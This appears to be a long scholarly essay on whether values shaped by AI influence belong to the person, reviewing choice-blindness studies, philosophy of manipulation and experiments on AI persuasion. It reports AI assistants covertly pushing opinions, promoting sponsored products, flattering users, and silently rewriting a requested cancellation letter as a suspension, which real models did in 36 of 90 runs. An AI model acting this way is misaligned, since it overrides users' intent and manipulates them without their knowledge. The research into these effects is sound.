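Anthropic's constitution for Claude appeals to what a user would endorse on reflection, and Christman's later account depends on whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she knew its history. Both assume that people can judge their own desires fairly well, which psychologists have long had reasons to doubt. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they cited differences that did not exist.

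The stockings experiment shows that the group was mistaken about its reasons, but any one person might have chosen the right-hand pair for a reason other than its position. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present a way to continue this research, which they call choice blindness. The experimenters secretly swap what a person chose for what she rejected, then ask her to explain her choice. If she cites a feature that only the rejected option has, her explanation must be false.

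### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the other woman, then asked participants why they had chosen her. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13 per cent), and in no more than 26 per cent when later reports are included. They were no better at noticing when the two women looked very different.

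Participants' explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected woman had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn face.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were too polite to say so. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect remains when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

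Wu repeated the experiment with answers written by AI. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair, as raters do when companies train models on human preferences. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent. One person who had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus was shown a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

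The 9 per cent figure makes the result look more dramatic than it is. Eleven people objected to at least one swap, and nine who had never objected described the trick afterwards. Wu also used AI models, with manual checks, to sort the justifications by content. About 35 per cent fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, 21 per cent fitted the swapped one, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. Many participants probably had only weak preferences, since they agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs just 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Companies do not swap their raters' choices, so the experiment does not give an error rate for training data.

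### Moral and political attitudes

People presumably care more about their moral views than about strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave participants a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, and used a trick to reverse two of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had written moments before. Still, participants noticed more often than with faces. According to Wu, they caught between a third and a half of the reversals at the time.

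Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether false feedback about people's political opinions changes what they think later. In the first of two experiments, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers altered some of the answers before showing them back. According to 1cademy's summary, *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), one group only had to acknowledge the answers on the screen, while the other also had to argue for them. Participants accepted the false answers as their own about half the time. The feedback still influenced their attitudes a week later, and more strongly if they had argued for the false answers. People who were more involved in politics were no better at correcting the false answers, but those who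 scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were.

*Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of the same kind, suggests that people treat their survey answers as evidence of what they think and come up with reasons to support them. It claims only that false feedback can change how people see themselves "at least momentarily". Strandberg and colleagues likewise conclude that political opinions can be stable in everyday life but flexible once people start arguing for them.

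### What a missed switch means for endorsement

Suppose the teacher's AI assistant summarises their conversations and tells her she has often said she would rather look after patients than teach, when she had only said she was tired. The experiments suggest that she might accept the summary and explain why it was true, and that explaining it could make her believe it more firmly. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments tested a chat assistant that misreports what someone wrote, but it is a good reason for her to reread her own messages instead of relying on a summary.

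The experiments also make sincere endorsement weaker evidence of what a person valued earlier. If the teacher says in week six that she has always wanted to care for people, and gives good reasons, she may have thought of those reasons that evening. Her approval now could still be real, but it doesn't show that she approved of the goal before the assistant suggested it.

People who miss a switch may still have values of their own, including the value they then defend. Suppose a survey asks whether security matters more than privacy. A woman who cares about both marks "yes", doesn't notice when her answer is changed to "no", and argues sincerely for privacy. She has forgotten which answer she marked, but she may have valued privacy for years. Someone who doesn't mention a switch may also still hold her original preference, since many of Wu's participants justified the swapped answer with reasons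 that fitted their original choice.

The lasting changes are harder to explain this way. Someone whose view of a tax moved because of a false record resembles a mild, real-life version of Beth, the professor whose dean had her brainwashed. If this person is now satisfied with her view, Frankfurt's theory counts it as hers. Christman's 1991 account probably does not, because people who notice a false answer tend to correct it, which suggests that she would have resisted the change. Mele would ask whether the trick bypassed her judgment. She did reason about the tax, though from a false premise about herself, and she can presumably still change her mind. On Colburn's view, it matters whether she would keep her new opinion after learning about the trick. Researchers could test this by telling participants what happened and asking for their views again some weeks later.

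### Approval and the "true self"

People often describe a change they welcome as becoming who they really are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. In a second study, observers' own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be. If a man gives up his religion, for example, this tendency would make a secular friend more likely than a devout one to think the change reflects his true self.

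Lee and Feldman repeated two of the studies with about 800 people, and Chambers (2025) calls the replication successful in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*. Participants thought morally good changes reflected a person's true self more than bad or neutral ones did. Both liberals and conservatives also thought changes they agreed with politically reflected the true self more than other changes did. One reviewer noted that stating their politics first might have encouraged participants to answer consistently, but thought the effects were too large for this to matter much.

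Factors other than moral approval also influenced the ratings. *Reply to decision letter #372*, in which Lee and Feldman respond to their reviewers, reports that neutral changes scored lowest, below bad ones. People may therefore connect the true self with whatever is morally important, and with good qualities most of all. Their manuscript, *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, reports that ratings also rose slightly the more participants thought a change fitted social norms, with correlations mostly between 0.07 and 0.30. AKBAN's *Weekend quote* (2017) reproduces a passage in which De Freitas and colleagues report finding belief in a morally good true self in all four cultures they tested.

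Most people admire nurses, so the teacher's friends are likely to say she has found her calling. If the same six weeks of automatic praise had led her to sell payday loans, they would probably say the assistant had swayed her. She may make the same mistake about herself, since Chambers notes that people consistently see their own true selves as virtuous.

Some of this tendency could be reasonable. On Watson's account, a person's values have a special claim to represent her, so her own moral approval of nursing is relevant. Reasons-responsive theorists might add that someone who comes to care about the right things shows that she can recognise reasons. But on both views, an observer's politics don't determine what belongs to someone else. If liberals and conservatives disagree about whether the same change is authentic, and each side credits the changes it likes, at least one side is not detecting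 a fact about the person.

### What people object to in manipulation

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks calmly about his values, decides to kill a woman he hates and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses what he did. In one version, a scientist took Bill from an orphanage and secretly raised him to want her dead. In the other, a family adopted Bill and he came to hate her by chance. Ninety-one per cent agreed that Bill killed of his own free will when his hatred arose by chance, but only 36 per cent agreed when the scientist had indoctrinated him. Most people evidently didn't think wholehearted endorsement was enough to make the killing free.

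Participants also rated whether Bill's upbringing had left him misinformed and whether the killing reflected who he was "deep down inside". These ratings statistically accounted for 82 per cent of the manipulation's effect on judgments about his freedom, and the remaining effect was not significant. Another 120 people read the indoctrination version with an added paragraph in which Bill had learned right from wrong and knew the truth about his victim. Of these, 66 per cent said he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people object to the damage manipulation does to a person's abilities, not to their lack of ultimate control over where their values came from.

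Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a new survey. Most of manipulation's effect in it did not depend on doubts about the deep self. Those doubts came mainly from the belief that something outside the person's control ultimately explained the action, and from the doubts about free will that resulted. On this interpretation, people decide what someone truly wants partly by considering where the want came from. The question "Is this what she really wants?" would then not test endorsement alone, because the answers would already reflect her history. Sripada's data cannot rule this out, because participants gave all their ratings in one sitting and the statistics do not establish which judgment led to which.

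In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, each with 480 people, and varied one feature of the manipulation at a time. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a drugged pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill, and he knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In a comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut and splashes the businessman with hot coffee, and he kills Cedric to avoid being scalded.

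Participants rated the businessman's free will, moral responsibility, blame and role in causing the death on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings. It made no significant difference whether a human or an animal had started the chain of events, whether the human's first action was intentional, or whether the human foresaw its effect on the second person. The next table gives the average ratings across all six stories for people who killed intentionally, as the businessman did.

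| What the manipulator also did | Rating without it | Rating with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 | 0.36 |
| Intended the death, by changing the second person's surroundings | 5.44 | 4.87 | 0.57 |
| Bypassed the second person's judgment instead of changing the surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 | 1.79 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect. The manipulator intended the death in both versions of the bypassing experiment, so his intention cannot explain the drop. That supports Mele's idea that bypassing matters in its own right. But a man might be horrified if a drug made him desperate to kill, and participants weren't told whether he endorsed the desire. They may have been responding to a lack of endorsement as well as to the bypassing.

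The manipulator's intention may matter in other ways. Murray and Lombrozo report that Feltz (2013) found people excused someone more when another person had caused the behaviour than when a brain tumour had. Mele's notion of bypassing applies equally to both, so his theory doesn't fully match ordinary judgments. Feltz also found that people judged all four of Pereboom's Professor Plum cases differently, whereas Pereboom argues that no difference between them matters for responsibility.

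In *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) tested a story closer to Beth's. Psychologists turn Sally, who has worked to become a good person, into a near duplicate of someone cruel. Fifty-eight per cent of participants denied that she was morally responsible for what she then did. When Sally had become cruel without the psychologists, only 2.9 per cent denied that she was responsible. The two versions of Sally also differed in their earlier efforts to be good, which may have affected participants' answers.

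In all these stories, the influence leads to something bad, so people's disapproval of the result could make them more willing to blame the manipulator or to think the act was not really the person's own. Taylor and Maranges suspect people would also refuse to praise Sally if psychologists had implanted kindness in her and she then gave to charity, but they did not test this. The true-self studies suggest that kindness would seem more authentic than cruelty. An experiment with implanted good values would help more in judging the teacher's case than another story about murder.

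### How much weight verdicts about cases can bear

Philosophers can have these problems too. Björnsson says that they disagree about the crucial cases and may notice the details that suit their theories, so surveys of people without a theory to defend are a useful check. Sripada adds that readers often imagine the same story differently and are poor at identifying which feature they are reacting to. One extra paragraph about Bill's education made people much more likely to think that he acted freely. Philosophers who disagree about Beth may likewise be making different assumptions about whether she can still question her new values.

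People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that people asked in the abstract tend to think determinism undermines responsibility, but tend to hold a particular wrongdoer responsible even in a deterministic world. *On manipulated agents and history sensitive compatibilism* (2021) suggests that someone who defends a view like Frankfurt's may conceive of responsibility differently from Mele, and so may not share his intuitions about manipulation. Asking more people about Beth would not settle that disagreement.

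Majority opinion also cannot establish what ownership is. *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay* (2009) argues that surveys are relevant when philosophers claim to describe a concept that ordinary people use. Surveys count for less against a theory that proposes a better standard than the ordinary one. The surveys about Bill, Sally and the businessman asked about freedom and responsibility rather than ownership, and a person can be free and responsible when she acts on a goal that is not fully her own.

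Verdicts about cases are most useful as evidence that a feature matters when two stories differ only in that feature and the verdict stays the same as other details change. The intuition that something is wrong when an influence bypasses a person's judgment meets this standard fairly well, since it appeared across six different stories. Verdicts are much weaker evidence about why the feature matters, so they cannot decide between Mele's explanation and Christman's. The teacher's sister could test her own verdict by imagining that the same six weeks of conversation had led the teacher to a career the sister dislikes. If she would then say the goal was not the teacher's own, her admiration for nurses is probably affecting her verdict.

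## Experiments on AI influence over attitudes and choices

Besides asking people to judge stories about manipulation, researchers can expose them to real influence from an AI system. Random assignment lets the researchers show that the system caused a change. Anyone applying a historical account has to establish this first, because an AI system that did not affect a desire cannot have made the desire's history defective.

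The experiments mostly concern opinions on public issues and small choices made in one sitting. None tracked how a personal goal, such as a change of career, developed over weeks. They bear on the teacher's case only indirectly, by showing what kinds of influence are possible and how well people notice them.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society, and for the other group, that it was bad.

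Participants whose AI assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that side in their posts. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the assistant favourable to social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers. The effect size, d, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and 0.2 is conventionally small. Laziness does not explain the whole effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards the assistant's side.

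Only 10 per cent of people called the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when it shared their opinion, and 30 per cent did when it opposed them. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Compared with writing alone, the assistant moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and its effect was stronger than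 the list's. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it immediately afterwards, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants who had AI help thought its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may have faded within weeks.

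### A hidden sponsor and a switched letter

An experiment on book recommendations closely resembles the case in which a training company secretly pays to promote nursing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent eBook readers choose one book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers chose a fifth of the titles at random to be sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. They then learned which books the system had promoted and decided again whether to keep the book or take the dollar.

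| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them high | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
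| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim made it harder to detect but also less persuasive.

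The persuasive and neutral chatbots had the same interface, so comparing them shows the effect of persuasion more exactly. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 56 per cent of those who chose a sponsored book after persuasion (34.4 of the 61.2 percentage points) would have chosen an unsponsored book with the neutral chatbot. But nobody can tell which people they are, so the experiment cannot establish the history of any one person's choice.

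An assistant can also change a decision while appearing to carry it out. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) asked 360 people to imagine that they had invested $10,000 in a startup. They worked with an AI assistant to write a letter urging others to invest. Then the lead investor withdrew some money, every participant decided to pull out, and they told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. For one group of 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference.

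Forty-five of the 60 sent the suspension letter. When Yang asked afterwards what they wanted, 34 of the 45 said suspension and 11 still said cancellation. Participants did not think this assistant had tried to change their minds any more than one that wrote the letter they had asked for. The switch does not account for every change of mind, because 43 per cent of the group whose assistant wrote the requested letter also ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70 per cent of the group whose letter was switched.

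Real models sometimes behave like the scripted assistant. Yang had six models talk with a simulated company founder who decided against selling shares to the public and asked the model to write an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's email announced a pause or delay instead.

### Moral and personal advice

Most of these experiments ended on the day they began, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in people's moral judgments persisted 14 to 16 days after a chatbot had influenced them. Only 47 people, with an average age of 22.6, completed the follow-up, and two weeks is a short time for a moral value to last. Still, a lasting change in values matters more for ownership than a changed opinion about fracking, because people use their values to decide whether to approve of their other desires.

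*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the history in which the assistant praises the teacher automatically. People discussed a personal issue for eight turns with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

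This is evidence against relying on an honest notice to make up for a history of automatic praise. However, the conversations were about whether people had already acted wrongly, and the results might differ for plans about the future. Someone who wants to feel innocent has a reason to believe the chatbot regardless of the label, whereas the teacher needs accurate advice because she wants to choose a job she will like.

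### Influence by open argument

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons she can examine, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Following Susser and colleagues, Jones and Bergen connect this difference with autonomy. A rationally persuaded person understands why her belief changed and authentically endorses it, while a manipulated person who reflects on her decision feels "played". Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp line between the two, for instance when someone selects true facts to support a case.

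According to Jones and Bergen, Costello and colleagues (2024) found that language models can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers partly credit the models' knowledge of obscure versions of each theory and of counterarguments that most people would not know. If that is right, the models gave each believer the evidence she needed to assess the version she held. But open discussion can also change beliefs for the worse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them.

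Their own four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The next table shows how much more agreement each persuader produced than a chat about a neutral topic. The AI figure is the sum of the human debaters' effect and the AI's lead over them.

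| Persuader | Added agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| AI | 12.9 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

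Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage over human debaters to how much information it can supply quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against AI disappeared.

That explanation seems to suggest that people were using their judgment, because people can assess facts. But a reader who receives 294 words full of claims within seconds cannot check many of them, and may be responding to the impression that the system knows a great deal. The limits on speed and length cannot show which of these happened, because they reduced both the number of reasons and the impression of mastery. The AI systems also argued for a side chosen in advance and were not instructed to find out which side was right.

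An AI assistant can also change people's opinions by asking questions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on policies with an AI system before discussing them in a group. They changed their minds earlier than participants in the control condition, but by the end the average change was no different. The paper notes that opinion shifts after such reflection could come from real thought or from steering, and treats the lack of a final difference as evidence against systematic steering. The control group was useful because without it the researchers might have credited the AI with the whole change. However, the averages could still match if the AI had pushed people in opposite directions.

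Warnings may work better against open argument than against writing suggestions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a general warning beforehand helped protect people against a language model's attempts to change their attitudes. This may be because people know what to resist when they face an argument, but find it harder to separate their own thoughts from a suggestion that completes their sentence. The failed labels on flattering and book-selling chatbots do not fit this explanation well, since those were conversations too. A smaller shift in attitude is also not always an improvement, because a person who distrusts everything after a warning will ignore good reasons as well as bad ones.

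### What people think once they know

Two of the experiments partly test for alienation in Christman's (2009) sense, because the researchers told participants about the influence and then measured their attitudes or choices.

In the second autocomplete experiment, participants who learned about the bias after writing still held attitudes closer to the assistant's. Scientific American quotes Naaman as saying that the researchers had told people before and after "and nothing helped". He treats this as a failure to protect them, but it could also mean that they stood by their new opinions. The data don't show which reading is right. Participants were told that the suggestions were biased, not that their own opinions had moved, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, so they could not reject a change they didn't believe had happened. The researchers had everyone's earlier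 answers, so a future version could show participants their ratings from before and after and ask which one they accept.

In the book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Before disclosure, between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept their book. Disclosure reduced that share by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs. Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants largely stuck with their choices even after learning how the chatbot had influenced them.

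This is weaker evidence of endorsement than it looks. The figures cover everyone in each group, including people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had nothing to reconsider. Most participants had already taken the dollar. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start, so some of them may have been annoyed at the experiment rather than shocked by a discovery. Keeping a book shows only that someone still wants it, and she may not approve of how she came to want it.

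Even a better measure of endorsement would not settle the disagreement between Frankfurt and Mele about Beth, because a sufficiently thorough influence would also produce the endorsement. The test of whether a person feels "played" has the same limitation, since it detects only manipulation that leaves her able to object.

The other experiments offer less evidence about endorsement. Jakesch and colleagues list no survey question asked after disclosure, and Yang explained the scripted replies only at the end of the session. The main results of Hackenburg and colleagues concern agreement and donations, which do not show whether people approved of how the AI had persuaded them.

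### Why an unnoticed influence need not bypass judgment

Participants in these studies often failed to notice that an assistant was biased or that it had affected them. This does not show that the assistant bypassed their judgment, which depends on how the influence worked rather than on whether they noticed it. The teacher might read in a newspaper that hospitals pay for training, forget the article, and find months later that nursing appeals to her more. She assessed the fact when she read it, even though she does not know that the article changed her mind. Awareness does not rule out bypassing either, since someone may know that an assistant's praise is automatic and still warm to the plan it praises.

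Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify how co-writing changes attitudes, and listed three possibilities. They differ in how much they involve a person's judgment:

- **Biased scanning.** Writing with the assistant makes one side's arguments easier to recall. The writer still weighs reasons, but the assistant has influenced which ones come to mind, much as the sponsored assistant does with the teacher.
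- **Self-perception.** The writer infers from her essay that she must favour standardised tests. She is reasoning from a misleading clue about herself, as people seem to do in the choice blindness experiments.
- **Cognitive dissonance.** The writer adjusts her stated attitude to fit what she has written. Here the wish for consistency does the work, not the merits of the tests, so this comes nearest to bypassing. But Williams-Ceci describes the adjustment as conscious, so it might be the easiest of the three to notice.

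Jakesch and colleagues argue that the influence was at least partly subconscious. Their participants leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas convincing arguments should change people's minds gradually. This supports their claim but doesn't settle it, since the first suggestion could contain a good argument. The weaker effect of the plain list is also ambiguous. It shows that seeing the arguments doesn't fully explain the influence, but people may skim a list and read a suggestion closely because it appears in their own sentence. In that case, the assistant would have engaged their judgment more than the list did.

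Yang's switched letter raises the same problem. The whole letter was visible in the chat, so some of the 34 people who then said they wanted suspension may have read it and agreed. Others may have missed the change and adopted the decision later. Yang measured their intentions only after they had sent the letter, and says the data cannot separate these explanations.

People can seem insensitive to reasons when they only lack information. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students talked with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. When the students received no feedback after each conversation, their confidence moved 43 to 46 percentage points towards the assistant's position, whichever assistant they had. In an earlier experiment with feedback, students came to rely on the assistants to different degrees, so they could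 assess an assistant once they had the information to do so. A test for bypassing must therefore give people the information they need and then check whether they use it.

### An experiment that could separate them

Yang suggests varying how the assistant presents the alternative. It could offer suspension as a separate option, put it in the letter without comment, or point out the change and ask the user to confirm it. If people chose suspension equally often in all three cases, they probably did not accept the unmarked change because they missed it. If far fewer chose it when the assistant asked them directly, people accepted the unmarked change largely because the assistant had not asked them about it.

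For a new goal, researchers would also need to vary the quality of the assistant's reasons. They could recruit people considering an evening class, a harmless choice, and record their interests several weeks before the conversations. In two groups, the assistant would recommend the same class in equally long and friendly messages. It would give one group reasons that suited each participant's stated interests and the other group irrelevant reasons. The researchers would tell half of each of these groups in advance that the assistant was promoting the class. A third group would talk with an assistant that recommended nothing.

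| Comparison | If the influence works through judgment | If it bypasses judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons or irrelevant ones | Good reasons have more effect | Both have about the same effect |
| Researchers later refute the main reason | Interest in the class falls | Interest stays about the same |

The table omits disclosure because disclosure cannot separate the two explanations. Participants who keep their interest after a warning may have been unable to resist the influence, or they may have judged the reasons good regardless of who supplied them. For the same reason, the failed warnings in the autocomplete and book experiments do not prove bypassing.

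Equal effects from good and irrelevant reasons would not prove that the conversation bypassed participants' reasoning either, because some people reason badly. The researchers would first have to check that participants could tell the two kinds apart when reading them on a plain page. If they could, but both kinds swayed them equally in conversation with a friendly assistant, that would be strong evidence that the conversation had bypassed that ability. The researchers would also need to present the refutation soon afterwards, before participants tried the class and found new reasons that way.

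Several weeks later, without the assistant present, the researchers could show each participant how her interest had changed and what had influenced it. They could ask whether she still wanted to take the class, which bears on Frankfurt's account, and whether the interest now felt foreign to her, which bears on Christman's later account. Similar conversations with people who had become interested without a recommendation would show how much interest fades anyway. For Christman's 1991 account, the researchers would have to describe the process to some participants before it began and ask whether they would object, because by the end the influence may have changed their answer.

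To apply Mele's account, the researchers would also need to measure whether people can get rid of the new interest. They could ask participants who wanted to lose it to try, and count how many succeeded. If most succeeded within a few days, Mele would still count the interest as theirs while they had it, even if the assistant had bypassed their judgment to produce it.

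## Records of real conversations and individual cases

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and usually stop after one sitting. Records of ordinary use show what people ask an assistant when their own marriages, jobs and beliefs are at stake. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, to find out how often such conversations could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values.

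Anthropic has a stake in the answer. The paper, which appeared in January 2026, listed its first two authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, at Anthropic, Raymond Douglas at the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, and David Duvenaud at Toronto. Anthropic's Claude models also did the rating. The researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants.

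### What the researchers looked for

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments do not reflect her own values; or
3. her actions do not fit her values.

In one example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might push her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs come before the environment, which would distort her value judgment. Or she might let it write her public comment to save time, and the comment might not express her position. Her beliefs and values would then be intact, but her action would not fit them.

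A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation created the potential for distortion. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her illness. Whether this harms the patient's autonomy depends on what the doctor does. The researchers call a distortion "actualised" if it happens, for example when someone sends a message that misrepresents them and then regrets it.

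The analysis had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little bearing on autonomy, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of these for all three kinds of potential, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.
3. Where Opus found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened.
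4. Software grouped similar conversations and a model summarised each group, so the researchers did not have to read private chats.

For value judgments, the rating depends on how much of the judgment the user leaves to the assistant, how high the stakes are and how confident the assistant sounds. In one example from the instructions, which resembles the teacher's situation, a user wants to study art but their parents want them to study engineering. The assistant replies that the parents are right and that the user should listen to them. This reply alone counts as moderate potential because the decision is important and the assistant expresses no doubt.

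### How often it happens, and where

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports Anthropic's rates for severe potential. The table lists them beside the actualised cases that Sharma and colleagues detected.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Actualised cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
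| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The actualised cases can outnumber the conversations with severe potential because they also include conversations with only moderate potential. Milder forms of potential were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An overall average therefore understates the risk for someone like the teacher, who talks about her exhaustion and her father's illness.

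These rates are rough. To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. A reader who commented on the announcement, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, reasonably suspected that the rate of false alarms might exceed such low rates. If Opus wrongly marked just 5 in every 1,000 of all the conversations it rated as severe for beliefs, that would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half of all the severe cases of that kind. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The first screen also missed cases, discarding about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. The large differences between topics are more trustworthy than any single rate.

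### A rising trend and high ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the releases cannot fully explain it. People also talked more about high-risk topics, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable, or the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and troubling personal conversations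 will make up a larger share of the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and their data are not sufficient to do so.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or made a value judgment that was not their own. These low ratings are unsurprising because the signs often included regret.

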